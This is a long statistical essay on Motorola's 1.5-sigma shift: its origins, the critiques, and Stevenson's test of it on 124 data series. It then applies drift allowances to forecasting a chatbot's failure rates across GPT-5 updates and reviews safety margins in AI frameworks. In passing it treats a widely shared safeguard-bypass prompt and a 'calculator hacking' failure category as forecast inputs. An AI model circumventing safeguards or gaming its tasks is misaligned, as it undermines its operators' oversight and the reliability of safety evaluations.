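The same 1.5 sigma shift multiplies defects by 25 in one row of the table and by about 1,700 in another because of the shape of the normal curve. The curve's height at *z* is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), so moving 1.5 sigma closer to the average multiplies the height by e^(1.5*z* − 1.125). This factor is about 29 when *z* is 3 and about 2,600 when *z* is 6. The multipliers in the table are smaller mainly because a centred process has two tails and the shift enlarges only one of them. In this range, each extra sigma of margin makes the multiplier about four times as large.

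A defect rate can rise by a large factor and still be low. The shift multiplies the six-sigma process's defect rate by about 1,700, but that brings it to only 3.4 bad parts per million. The three-sigma process's rate rises by a factor of 25, to one bad part in every 15. Smith's wider margin works because the shifted process is still far from the limits.

The table also shows that no single failure-rate multiplier can represent a 1.5-sigma shift. The multiplier depends on how far the process was from its limits before the shift and on the assumption that its measurements follow a normal curve.

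### How a design margin became a quality score

Motorola's data book lists the 1.5-sigma shift as a "worst case", alongside the defect rate for a centred process. A forum thread, *What is the conversion for PPM defects vs. Sigma Equivalents?*, quotes a similar account of an earlier company document, "Our Six Sigma Challenge". According to this account, Motorola argued that a product designed with six-sigma limits would be so robust that even a 1.5-sigma shift would add only about three defects per million. People then took this worst case as the definition of six-sigma quality.

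Rip Stauffer describes the same change in a comment on Flaig's *Is the 1.5 Sigma Shift an ‘Ill-Conceived Safety Margin?’* (2014). He writes that Harry told engineers to simulate a product with all its critical components shifted by 1.5 sigma in the worst direction, to see whether the product would still work. Training materials later extended this to a table that assumes a process could run with such a shift indefinitely.

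Part of the change came from applying sigma levels to counts. As Pyzdek, in *Motorola's Six Sigma Program*, explains, the company extended its goal to pass-or-fail data by converting the six-sigma requirement into an equivalent share of good results. A billing department has no diameter to measure, but it can count wrong invoices, look up the rate in a table and report a sigma level. The usual table follows this formula:

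sigma level = Φ⁻¹(1 − defects per million ÷ 1,000,000) + 1.5

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of good results back into a number of standard deviations. Engineers designing a process subtract 1.5 sigma from the margin and expect more defects, but when they use the table they add 1.5 to the result, which makes the process look better. Suppose the department counts 6,210 wrong invoices per million over a year. That corresponds to 2.5 standard deviations, but the table lists it as four sigma. Anyone who looks up four sigma on an ordinary two-sided normal curve will find 63 defects per million, about a hundredth of the actual count.

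A failure count taken over a whole year already includes the effect of any drift during that year. Adding 1.5 to the sigma level calculated from that count gives a guess at how well the process would have performed in a short study that nobody ran. The same addition would rate the example chatbot's 10 failures per 100,000 turns at 5.2 sigma, although that figure contains no information about drift.

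Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, show how widely the convention spread. They looked through more than 100 books on quality and found 26 with sigma level tables, all with the shift built in. Nineteen of the 26 included only defects beyond the limit that the average had moved towards. The omission is negligible at six sigma, but at one sigma it leaves out 6,210 defects per million, lowering the total from 697,672 to 691,462. Weltman and Swink added the missing defects and kept the 1.5-sigma shift. They acknowledged that the actual drift may differ from 1.5 sigma, and that this could cause larger errors than the one they had fixed.

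## Was the 1.5-sigma allowance justified?

Weltman and Swink corrected the sigma tables without asking where the 1.5-sigma allowance came from. Its defenders have cited experience at Motorola, shifts that control charts miss, sampling error and the tendency of processes to wander. These are good reasons for some allowance, but none of them justifies using 1.5 sigma for every process. Stevenson measured how far the average moved in 124 series of factory data, and in more than a third of them it moved by more than 1.5 sigma.

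### Experience at Motorola

Harry writes on iSixSigma that Smith believed the typical shift was about 1.5 sigma, and that the engineers relied on data from many kinds of electronic device. They concluded that defect rates followed a process's long-term capability and not the result of a short study. That is plausible, but the data behind the 1.5 figure are missing. Stevenson points out that Harry and Stewart cited no process studies when they described the allowance in 1988. Ten years later, Harry wrote that research had shown that typical processes drift off centre, again without citing any.

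Tony Burns, a chemical engineer and persistent critic of Six Sigma, says in a comment on Wheeler's *The Problem With Sigma Levels* (2026) that the figure came from one moulding process, which drifted by as much as 1.5 sigma because of needless adjustments. Without the data, nobody outside Motorola can tell whether 1.5 was an average, a maximum or a single case.

Smith may also have mistaken chance variation for drift. The statistics website GIGAcalculator objects that he gave no confidence limits for his measurements of how much the average shifted between batches. Even if the process is stable, the average of four parts varies with a standard deviation of half a sigma. Among 25 such batches, the most extreme average will typically be about 1.1 sigma from the true average by chance. An engineer who took that batch as evidence of drift would infer a shift most of the way to 1.5 sigma, even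 though the process had not changed.

According to Burns, Harry first derived the number from the height of a stack of discs, a standard problem in tolerance design. If ten discs may each be up to 0.1 mm too thick or too thin, the stack could be off by up to 1 mm, but the errors will usually partly cancel. Designers therefore often combine the tolerances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.32 mm. In 1962, the engineer Arthur Bender recommended multiplying that result by 1.5, giving 0.47 mm, because real parts are less well centred than the formula assumes.

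Bender multiplies the spread by 1.5, while Motorola adds 1.5 sigma to it. The two methods agree at three sigma, since 3 × 1.5 and 3 + 1.5 are both 4.5, but at four sigma they give 6 and 5.5. Bender's figure is also a rule of thumb for assemblies, so it is weak evidence of how far the average of a single process will move.

### Shifts that a control chart misses

Another defence is that inspectors can miss a shift of 1.5σ. Stevenson reports that Praveen Gupta, a writer on Six Sigma, was unsure how Smith had arrived at 1.5 but connected it with control charts based on samples of four. The average of four parts varies half as much as a single part, so the chart's limits are 3σ/√4 = 1.5σ from the centre. If the process average moves by 1.5σ, the sample averages will be centred on one of the limits, and half of them will still fall inside it.

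Davis Bothe, a quality consultant, defended the allowance in 2002. He reasoned that a factory corrects the shifts it detects, so a forecast should allow for the ones it is likely to miss. Any one sample has a 50 percent chance of missing a shift of 1.5 sigma, and a higher chance of missing a smaller shift.

The weakness of the argument is that inspectors keep taking samples. This illustration assumes independent samples of four. The last column gives the defect rate while the shift lasts, for a process with limits at six sigma:

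| Shift | Chance that one sample detects it | Average samples until detection | Chance that ten samples all miss it | Defects per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 sigma | 2.3% | 44 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 1.0 sigma | 16% | 6.3 | 18% | 0.3 |
| 1.5 sigma | 50% | 2.0 | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| 2.0 sigma | 84% | 1.2 | almost zero | 32 |

Rip Stauffer makes this objection in a comment under Burns's *Six Sigma Psychology* (2012). The usual figure of 3.4 defects per million requires the average to move 1.5 sigma and stay there without the control chart ever signaling, and he puts the odds of that at zero. He exaggerates only slightly, since the chance of such a shift going undetected for even ten samples is about 1 in 1,000. If a shift of this size instead occurred once in every 80 samples and lasted for two, the long-run rate would be about 0.09 defects per million, a fortieth of the usual figure.

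Large shifts can do more harm than small ones, even though a control chart catches them sooner. A half-sigma shift goes undetected for 44 samples on average, but a two-sigma shift causes about 45 times as many defects before anyone notices it. An allowance based on what a chart can miss therefore leaves out some of the worst damage.

The size of the allowance also depends on the inspection plan. With samples of *n* parts, a shift of 3/√*n* sigma has an even chance of detection. That is 1.73 sigma for three parts, 1.34 for five and 0.75 for sixteen. By this reasoning, a factory could halve its 1.5-sigma allowance by measuring sixteen parts at a time, even though the process would drift as before. Other charts are better for detecting small shifts. Stevenson describes two that combine information from successive samples. The cumulative sum chart adds up deviations from the average, and the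 exponentially weighted moving average gives recent samples more weight.

According to GIGAcalculator, Bothe allowed for shifts other than 1.5 sigma, including zero for particularly stable processes, while Harry insisted on 1.5 sigma when converting short-term results into long-term forecasts.

### Harry's chi-squared derivation

Harry later offered a different explanation. In an answer on iSixSigma, he wrote that random sampling error alone could account for the allowance, and that it was not a "literal" shift in the average at all. He called it a by-product of the chi-squared distribution, representing the worst-case error in a short study's estimate of a process's variation. The answer gives no figures, but the usual version assumes 30 parts and 99.5 percent confidence, and goes as follows:

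1. Measure 30 parts from a normally distributed process and calculate their standard deviation, *s*. The true value, σ, is unknown.
2. The quantity 29*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. It has only a 0.5 percent chance of being below 13.12.
3. With 99.5 percent confidence, σ is therefore no larger than *s* × √(29/13.12) = 1.487*s*.
4. In that worst case, a distance of three true standard deviations equals 3 × 1.487 = 4.46 measured ones.
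5. The difference, 4.46 − 3 = 1.46, is close to 1.5.

The arithmetic is correct, but other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Parts measured | "Shift" at 95% confidence | "Shift" at 99.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.94 | 3.83 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Harry acknowledged on iSixSigma that the result varies with the accepted risk and the degrees of freedom, but argued that typical conditions give about 1.5. Those conditions are hard to accept as typical, since only one study in 200 would underestimate the variation by this much.

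The derivation also gives a shift of 1.46 sigma only when the limits are at three sigma. If the true standard deviation is 1.487 times the measured one, limits measured as six sigma away are really 6/1.487 = 4.04 sigma away. A centred process would then make about 54 defective parts per million. That is 16 times as many as the 1.5-sigma shift predicts, although this worst case is supposed to justify the shift.

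A more basic problem is that a larger study reduces sampling error but not drift. If an engineer measured a million parts in one day, Harry's correction would almost vanish, but the cutting tool would still wear down over the following month. His explanation also conflicts with the account that Smith was originally worried about something suddenly knocking a process off centre.

### Processes that wander

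The statisticians George Box and Alberto Luceño gave a more respectable defence of allowing for drift. In passages quoted in Wynne's *George Box and the 1.5-Sigma Shift*, they welcomed the admission that a process average can be expected to move even under good quality control. They argued that a factory may detect drift without being able to identify its cause, or to eliminate it at a reasonable cost. They were replying to the traditional view that drift has special causes, which engineers should find and remove.

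One proposal was to measure the drift and repeatedly adjust the process to counteract it, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. This could remove much of the drift that Six Sigma allows for, and so permit tighter specifications.

Wynne, who writes from experience on the production floor, calls this an attack on a straw man. He says the people running a process know that it drifts, which is one of the main reasons for using control charts, and they correct it before a large shift develops. He also complains that nobody has shown the proposed adjustments to be practical.

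Box and Luceño also claimed that the second law of thermodynamics makes a fixed average impossible. Wynne rightly answers that a factory isn't a closed system, since people keep supplying energy, materials and repairs. But he states the law backwards, saying that entropy in a closed system never increases, when it actually never decreases.

The practical claim does not depend on the physics. Stevenson cites Alwan and Roberts, who found that 86 percent of the control charts in the literature had undetected autocorrelation, meaning successive measurements were related although the charts' limits assumed they were not. He also quotes the statistician Russell Boyles, who argued that restricting capability indices to processes in strict statistical control would rule out almost all high-tech manufacturing.

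But if processes wander, a fixed allowance is harder to defend. Suppose a process average moves up or down at random by 0.1 sigma each day and nobody adjusts it. Its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, reaching 1.5 sigma after 225 days and 3 sigma after 900, so a 1.5-sigma allowance matches the typical drift only at 225 days. If operators did adjust the process, the distance would depend mainly on how often and how well they corrected it. Box and Luceño's argument therefore supports studying and controlling drift, but it doesn't provide a particular number for the allowance.

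### Stevenson's 124 series

Stevenson set out to test the 1.5-sigma allowance directly, using data from a company in the American Midwest that made off-highway vehicles. His rule was to use processes with at least 100 measurements covering at least six months. Turning, in which a tool shapes a rotating piece of metal, accounted for 57 of the 124 series. The rest came from assembly, foundry work, grinding and other operations, along with a few business measures such as warranty costs.

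Stevenson divided each series into stretches with different averages. He found the boundaries by eye, using a plot of cumulative deviations, and then checked them statistically. He measured the shift as the distance from the overall average to the stretch average furthest from it, divided by the standard deviation within stretches, so each series contributed its largest shift.

The average of these largest shifts was 1.52 sigma, remarkably close to Motorola's number. The median was lower, at 1.34, because a minority of series moved much further than the rest. The table divides them into Stevenson's three groups. The last column is an illustration that applies each group's average shift to a process with limits at six sigma:

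| Largest shift | Series | Average shift in group | Defects per million after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 sigma | 78 | 1.02 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 to 2.25 sigma | 28 | 1.76 | 11 |
| Above 2.25 sigma | 18 | 3.29 | 3,300 |

An allowance of 1.5 sigma would have been too small for 46 of the 124 series (37 percent) and larger than necessary for most of the others. Stevenson rejected the hypothesis that process averages stay within 1.5 sigma.

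The agreement between the two averages is also less useful than it looks, because the defect rate rises much faster than the shift. A shift of 1.5 sigma gives 3.4 defects per million, but calculating the defect rate for each group first and then averaging over all 124 series gives about 490 per million, some 140 times as many. Nearly all of these defects come from the 18 series in the bottom row. A manufacturer who planned for the average shift would have greatly underestimated total defects, even if the average was exactly right.

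The largest shift in each series varied with the type of process, averaging 1.20 sigma across the 57 turning series and 3.26 sigma across the four warranty series, a statistically significant difference. Time-series models classed 88 of the 124 series as non-stationary, meaning they had no fixed average to return to. This supports Box and Luceño's description of wandering processes, at least in this company.

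Stevenson's method probably overstates how far the averages moved, because the most extreme stretch in a long record reflects some chance variation as well as real movement. Twenty-five series fitted a model with a constant average and random variation around it, yet their largest shifts averaged 0.97 sigma. The largest shifts also typically lasted about 16 sampling intervals rather than the whole record, so the 490 defects per million would apply only if every process stayed at its worst. Sixteen intervals could mean hours in one process and months in another.

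That duration is still much longer than the two samples a chart should need to detect a shift of 1.5 sigma. This may be partly because the company tolerated some drift on purpose. Stevenson explains that it was cheaper to keep using a cutting tool until parts approached the limit of their permitted size than to replace it whenever the average moved. The long stretches therefore do not prove that inspectors missed the changes.

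In another respect, the method may understate the problem for a forecaster. Stevenson measured each shift from the average of the full record, which someone running a short study does not yet have. If the process is 1.5 sigma above its long-run average during the study and later moves to 1.5 sigma below it, it will have shifted 3 sigma from the study's result.

Stevenson also chose the processes with a group of company experts rather than at random, and managers helped select the performance measures. He warns that the choice may reflect what management wanted to improve, and that other companies could get different results. His data are good evidence that no single shift fitted all of this manufacturer's processes, but they cannot establish how common large shifts are elsewhere.

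### Wheeler's and Pyzdek's objections

Donald Wheeler, a statistician who has long taught the use of control charts, rejects the allowance altogether. He argues that no standard shift can compensate for unplanned changes in an unpredictable process. In one of his examples, batch averages ranged from 5 sigma below the overall average to 10 sigma above it. Some of his clients' processes shifted by 8 or 9 sigma, and one by as much as 30.

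These cases rule out 1.5 sigma as an upper limit, but Wheeler chose them to make that point, so they are weak evidence about ordinary processes. Wheeler had written in earlier work that most changes of economic interest would be around three sigma or more. Bill Pound, a reader who had retired after 40 years in manufacturing, replied that most of the shifts he had seen were smaller. In 106 of Stevenson's 124 series, the largest shift was 2.25 sigma or less, which fits Pound's impression better.

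Wheeler thinks a more serious problem is that, even without drift, the data from a typical study cannot support estimates of a few defects per million. He fitted three different curves to the same 250 measurements, which had an average of 7.4 and a maximum of 27. All three looked reasonable over most of the data, but for an upper limit of 39.5, about six standard deviations above the average, they predicted 1,870, 257 and 39 defects per million.

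A normal curve with a 1.5-sigma shift would have predicted 1.4. A careful engineer would not have used a normal curve, because the measurements were clearly lopsided, but could not have determined from the data which of the other three curves was right. Since none of the 250 parts was beyond the limit, Wheeler calculates that the true defect rate could be as high as 19,000 per million. He estimates that an engineer would need at least 48,000 measurements to reduce that uncertainty to 100 per million. Choosing a shift of 1.5 sigma rather than 1.3 makes little difference compared with errors of this size.

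Thomas Pyzdek, a Six Sigma trainer and author, defended the allowance in Quality Digest in 2001 as a correction for whatever the model of a process leaves out, such as damage in shipping or the conditions in which customers use the product. He later changed his mind, but in the Pyzdek Institute's *It's Time To Ditch the 1.5-Sigma Shift* he still expects customers to get worse results than a capability study predicts. For the study, experts set up the process, use freshly calibrated instruments, buy material from a single approved supplier and remove unusual causes of variation as they appear. Ordinary production has fewer of these advantages.

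Pyzdek doubts that the deterioration will be exactly 1.5 sigma, and notes that a company with a good improvement programme should expect its processes to get better over time. When a reader reminded him of his earlier view, he replied that he had seen no studies showing that the correction makes forecasts more accurate, although people had used it for more than 30 years. The lack of such a test is perhaps the strongest objection to the correction. Many manufacturers had both the short studies and the later defect counts, so they could have compared forecasts with and without it.

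Some of Pyzdek's readers wanted to keep an allowance but fit it to the business. One, whose company used Six Sigma widely, said there was often no time for long studies and suggested estimating the shift from a company's own experience. Another, the statistician Rick Edgeman, pointed out that reducing a process's variation may reduce its drift in absolute terms without reducing the drift measured in sigmas.

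The vehicle shafts described earlier had a within-batch standard deviation of 4.74 microns, so a shift of 1.5 sigma would be 7.1 microns. If tool wear moved the average by that amount, and the supplier then halved the variation between neighbouring parts without changing how the tool wears, the same drift would be a shift of 3 sigma. The process would be better than before, because its limits would also be twice as many sigmas away, but an allowance fixed at 1.5 sigma would cover only half of the drift.

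### From a fixed allowance to a measured one

The original use of the number, as a worst case in design simulations, is easier to defend than its later use in forecasts. According to Stauffer's comment under Burns's article, Harry said he never meant it to become a production metric. An engineer can use a simulation to check whether a design tolerates a shift that large, which is useful even if such shifts are rare. To forecast defects, the engineer would also need to know how often shifts occur, how large they are and how long they last.

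Those quantities have to come from the process itself or from closely similar ones. Maleyeff and Krayenvenger (2004), in *Goal setting with Six Sigma mean shift determination*, took this approach with an aircraft part that had hundreds of laser-drilled holes. They used control charts to determine how far the process average shifted, then set a quality goal for the part based on that shift, the number of opportunities for a defect and the quality required of the finished part. They used this goal instead of the standard 3.4 defects per million. An estimate of the shift covers only the causes of drift that were active during data collection, so a new machine or supplier requires a new estimate.

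## How large should the allowance for drift be?

Maleyeff and Krayenvenger could measure their aircraft part's drift from its own control charts. A developer about to release a chatbot has only a test result and the records of earlier models. The developer can use the result as it stands, multiply it by a fixed factor, estimate an allowance from past drift, or calculate a worst-case bound. This illustration applies each method to the example of 10 failures in 100,000 turns:

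| Allowance | Highest rate allowed for, per 100,000 turns | Failures in 100 million turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 |
| Fixed factor of 4 | 40 | 40,000 |
| Estimated from past drift (95% upper limit) | 97, after the fourth update | about 58,000 |
| Worst case, if a quarter of the traffic changes | 25,010 | 25 million |

### No allowance

A developer who wants a single best guess has good reason to add no allowance for drift. Between successive GPT-5 models, the failure rates in nine categories rose 14 times and fell 13 times, so a forecaster had little reason to expect a rise rather than a fall. An allowance also doesn't help compare two candidate models, because multiplying both rates by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. A manager who hires people to review failures needs to know how many to expect, since a forecast of 40,000 would leave most of the reviewers idle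 if 10,000 occurred.

The unadjusted rate is a poor basis for a commitment. Williams and colleagues made 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, and 12 were too low. If OpenAI had committed to keeping each behaviour at or below its forecast rate, it would have broken that commitment in most categories within three weeks of release.

### A fixed factor

Engineers routinely specify crane and lift ropes several times stronger than the expected load requires. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes a similar "margin of safety" for general-purpose AI. Its example is fasteners on critical structures, which have a safety factor of 4 or more. Where such a large margin is impractical, it suggests more frequent inspections, additional process controls or more pessimistic assumptions about the worst conditions.

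The attraction of a fixed factor is that anyone can apply it and nobody can adjust it to get a product approved. It also requires no history, so a company releasing its first model could use it. The GPT-5 data allow a rough check of how large the factor would have to be. This table counts the cases in which the later rate was no higher than the earlier figure multiplied by the factor:

| Factor | Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Changes over one release | Changes over three releases |
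|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance) | 8 of 20 | 13 of 27 | 3 of 9 |
| 2 | 15 of 20 | 21 of 27 | 6 of 9 |
| 4 | 19 of 20 | 25 of 27 | 7 of 9 |
| 10 | 19 of 20 | 26 of 27 | 8 of 9 |

A factor of 4 works well over one release but less well over three. Over three releases, it was too small for extremism, which started from very few cases, and for sexual content involving minors, which became about five times as common. A factor that suits a forecast for the next month may therefore be too small for a year with four updates.

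There is no particular reason to use a factor of 4 here. The engineers who chose it for fasteners relied on their knowledge of metal, loads and the consequences of a break, which doesn't help estimate how often a chatbot's failure rate quadruples. The table provides some evidence about that, but a developer who uses it to pick a factor is already estimating the allowance from past drift.

### The 1.5-sigma shift applied to a chatbot

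Motorola's allowance for drift in manufacturing is another ready-made constant. To apply it literally, a developer would first convert the failure rate into a position on a normal curve. The measured rate of 0.0001 is the share of the curve that lies more than 3.72 standard deviations above the average. Moving the average 1.5 standard deviations towards that point leaves a distance of 2.22, and 1.32 percent of the curve lies beyond that. The forecast becomes about 1,320 failures per 100,000 turns, or 1.32 million in the year, which is 132 times the measured rate.

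The changes and forecast errors in the GPT-5 data are all much smaller than this. The largest change between releases was a factor of 17.9, or about 0.6 sigma on the same scale. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, an error of about 0.8 sigma.

The factor also depends on the starting rate. The same shift multiplies a rate of 1 failure per 100,000 turns by about 285, and a rate of 100 per 100,000 by about 56. Such differences make sense for a machined part, because the engineer has measured how far the parts are from the limit and how much they vary. For the vehicle shafts, a 1.5 sigma shift was a movement of 7.1 microns, which a gauge could detect.

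A turn that either fails or does not fail has no such measurement behind it. The figure of 3.72 is only the failure rate written in another form, and the shift of 1.5 does not correspond to a change in any quantity in the chatbot. One sign of this is that the forecast changes with the unit of counting, even though the chatbot and the test stay the same. Suppose the 100,000 turns came from 10,000 conversations of ten turns each, and each of the 10 failures occurred in a different conversation. The failure rate per conversation is then 1 in 1,000, which the shift raises to 5.6 percent. With one failure in each failed conversation, that would mean 560,000 failures in the year, compared with 1.32 million from the calculation per turn.

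A developer could create a scale, for example by having a grader score every response for danger from 0 to 100, and measure how far the scores move after each update. The developer could then use the measured drift and would not need Motorola's figure.

### Estimating the allowance from past drift

Drift in a failure rate is easier to handle as a factor than as a difference. A doubling followed by a tripling is a sixfold increase, whatever the starting rate. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so the variances of independent errors can be added. The illustrative calculation below uses natural logarithms and assumes that the errors are normally distributed on that scale.

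1. **Sampling error.** For a count of *c* failures, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 1/√*c*. With 10 failures, that is 0.32.
2. **Forecast error.** OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 for its simulations. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is log 1.5 ÷ 0.674 = 0.60.
3. **Updates.** The median change from one GPT-5 model to the next was also a factor of about 1.5, which gives 0.60 per update.
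4. **Combination.** If the effects of four updates accumulate, the total is √(0.32² + 0.60² + 4 × 0.60²) = 1.38.
5. **Upper limit.** On a normal curve, 95 percent of outcomes lie below 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. The upper factor is therefore e^(1.645 × 1.38), or about 9.7.

After the fourth update, the rate would thus have a 95 percent chance of being below 97 per 100,000. The updates contribute about three-quarters of the total variance and sampling error only about 5 percent. Testing ten million turns instead of 100,000 would reduce the factor only from 9.7 to about 9.1.

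Shortening the forecast helps more. The factor is 3.1 with no updates, 4.4 after one, 6.0 after two and 7.7 after three. A developer who plans to repeat the evaluation after every second update can therefore use an allowance of 6 instead of nearly 10.

When a test finds no failures, multiplying the observed rate by an allowance doesn't help, because the result is still zero. One cautious option is to multiply the rule of three's upper limit, 3 per 100,000, by about 9.1, the allowance for everything except sampling error. This gives about 27 per 100,000, which is higher than a true 95 percent limit because it combines two pessimistic values that are unlikely to occur together.

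### Do the effects of updates accumulate?

The factor of 9.7 assumes that each update changes the rate left by the previous one, so the rate tends to move further from the test result with every release. Failure rates may instead return to a stable level, for example because developers notice a behaviour that has become common and train the next model to avoid it. In that case, the rate tends to be no further from the test result after four updates than after one, and the calculation should include the spread of 0.60 for updates only once. The total spread becomes √(0.32² + 0.60² + 0.60²) = 0.91, and the upper factor falls to 4.4.

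The nine categories that Williams and colleagues followed across four models allow a small test. If changes accumulate, the median change should grow from a factor of 1.5 over one release to about 1.8 over two and 2.0 over three. If rates return to a stable level, it should stay near 1.5. The observed medians, calculated from the published rates, were these:

| Comparison | Releases apart | Median change |
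|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2.2 |

The rates seem to return to a stable level over two releases but to wander over three. The pattern also varies by category. Hate was almost exactly as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.1, while help with non-violent wrongdoing kept falling. Four models from one company are too few to show which pattern holds, so a developer deciding whether a release is safe should use the larger factor until a longer series justifies the smaller one.

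### Upper limits and expected counts

If the original model and its four updates handle 20 million turns each, the 95 percent upper limit for the whole year is about 58,000 failures. This is below the 97,000 that a rate of 97 per 100,000 would produce over the whole year, because the rate could reach that level only after the fourth update, and the earlier versions would already have handled most of the traffic.

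The average outcome is much lower, at about 18,600 failures, and the median is lower again, at about 11,000. The average exceeds the unadjusted 10,000 because an increase in the failure rate adds more failures than an equally likely decrease by the same factor removes. For example, a tenfold increase from 10 failures per 100,000 turns adds 90, while a tenfold decrease removes only 9.

The next table shows how the results depend on the assumptions about updates. It includes a larger spread of 0.85, explained below. The limits for the whole year are approximate.

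| Effects of updates | Spread per update | Upper factor after fourth update | Expected failures in the year | 95% limit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a stable level | 0.60 | 4.4 | 14,600 | 39,000 |
| Return to a stable level | 0.85 | 6.0 | 17,000 | 50,000 |
| Accumulate | 0.60 | 9.7 | 18,600 | 58,000 |
| Accumulate | 0.85 | 20 | 29,400 | 110,000 |

The expected counts differ by a factor of two and the upper factors by a factor of nearly five. Budgets and staffing plans, which depend mainly on the expected count, are therefore less sensitive to the choice of assumptions than a safety limit is.

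### How far to trust the calculation

The value of 0.60 per update comes from the median change, which is unaffected by the size of the largest changes. Calculating the spread from all 27 changes gives 0.85, because the few large jumps then count in full. Almost all of the difference comes from extremism, without which the spread is about 0.55. Some of the large jumps are probably chance variation in very small counts, so 0.85 may be too high for a behaviour as common as the one in the example, though it may be about right for one as rare as extremism.

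Large forecast errors are also more common than a normal curve predicts. If the errors followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.60, one as large as the factor of 21 for calculator hacking would occur about once in two million forecasts, but it occurred among just 20. OpenAI acknowledges that the largest errors can be roughly ten times the median one. The standard deviation of all 20 errors is 0.87, and using it together with 0.85 per update raises the upper factor from 20 to 24. This calculation still assumes a normal curve, which makes extreme errors too rare, so its 95 percent limit is more trustworthy than a 99.9 percent limit would be.

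Other assumptions make the allowance too large. The changes between releases come from real use, so they already include some sampling error, changes in what people asked and adaptation by users. Forecast error also includes sampling error. Adding these as if they were separate counts some uncertainty twice.

The calculation also assumes that rates are as likely to fall as to rise. In the GPT-5 data, rates rose by about 25 percent per release, averaged on the log scale. With so few releases, this could easily be chance, and leaving out extremism reduces the average increase to 10 percent. If the 25 percent increase were a real trend, four updates would multiply the rate by about 2.4, before any allowance for uncertainty.

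All the numbers here come from ordinary text conversations with one company's models over less than eight months, and cover behaviours that occurred between about 0.1 and 320 times per 100,000 turns. A developer with another product should use their own numbers. Nobody can measure past changes in the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the record of more common failures is not a substitute for that measurement.

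### Scenarios for new uses and new habits

The allowance for updates covers the ordinary changes in traffic that accompanied the GPT-5 releases, but not a change in what the product is for. Nobody has published data on how often a chatbot's agentic work grows sixfold in a year, or how often a working bypass spreads to one turn in a thousand, so any standard deviation for such events would be made up.

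A developer can still calculate what would happen if they occurred. In the earlier examples, growth in agentic work from 5 to 30 percent of turns raised the rate from 10 to 35 per 100,000, and a widely shared prompt added another 20. Each of these rates can then serve as the starting point for the allowance, as in this illustration:

| Scenario | Rate per 100,000 | Upper limit if updates return to a stable level | Upper limit if updates accumulate |
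|---|---|---|---|
| Use stays as tested | 10 | 44 | 97 |
| Agentic work grows to 30% | 35 | 155 | 340 |
| Agentic work grows and a prompt spreads | 55 | 240 | 530 |

The last two rows assume that an update changes every kind of failure by the same factor. They also slightly understate the sampling error, because the test included few agentic turns.

A developer may also want to give each scenario a probability. With probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the average rate would be 26.5 per 100,000. This average can help with planning, as long as the developer publishes the probabilities as personal judgements. Readers who think agentic work is almost certain to grow can then ignore the first row and use the others.

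### A worst-case bound

Sometimes a developer needs a limit that holds whatever users do. The bounds calculated earlier allow 25 million failures in the year if a quarter of the traffic changes, or 60 per 100,000 turns if no kind of use has grown more than sixfold and the rate within each kind is unchanged. Neither bound applies after a model update, because the old test places no upper limit on the new model's failure rate, which could in principle be 100%.

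These numbers are useless as forecasts, since a limit of 25 million would rule out almost any product. Worst-case reasoning works better when the developer controls the amount of use. In the example, one percent of a week's traffic is about 19,000 turns, so a developer who gives a new version only that share for its first week knows it cannot fail more than about 19,000 times, without assuming anything about the model. If each failure would be a minor nuisance, the developer may accept that risk to find out how the new version behaves.

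The same approach suits severe harms, where an estimate from past data would be least reliable. A chatbot without access to a company's payment system cannot empty the company's accounts, however far its failure rate drifts. This limit comes from the design of the system around the model, so it holds even if the model changes, until someone connects the chatbot to the payment system.

### Safety margins in published frameworks

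Regulators and AI companies already refer to such margins but have given no method for calculating them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps providers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and the chance that someone will circumvent the safeguards.

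These requirements correspond closely to parts of the calculation above. The forecast error of 0.60 measures the accuracy of past assessments, the effects of updates include later improvements in the model, and the shared prompt is a way to circumvent a safeguard. But the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a developer could use the example's data to defend a factor of either 4.4 or 20.

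The chapter also concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and calls for companies to define risk levels mainly by what a model can do. A margin on a capability score is a different quantity from a margin on a failure rate. A model may gain a dangerous ability but give harmful answers less often because it has also become better at refusing.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below dangerous capability levels, so that an alert comes before a model can reach those levels between full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. Tying this margin to the date of the next assessment is sensible, since the factor in the example nearly doubles, from 3.1 to 6.0, with only two updates. However, the framework gives no size for this "safety buffer", and outsiders cannot check whether past buffers lasted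 long enough.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies by the evaluation organisation METR, suggests basing part of the margin on "historical precedent" and considering the probability that someone will get around a safeguard. It leaves the numbers to each company, and METR says it does not consider the template sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

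Companies have been slow to justify their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 providers on whether they had shown that their thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within tolerable limits. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent, and six providers scored 10 percent or less, having made no visible attempt to show this. The review also criticises clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic take competitors' practices into account, which can shrink a company's margin when a competitor becomes careless.

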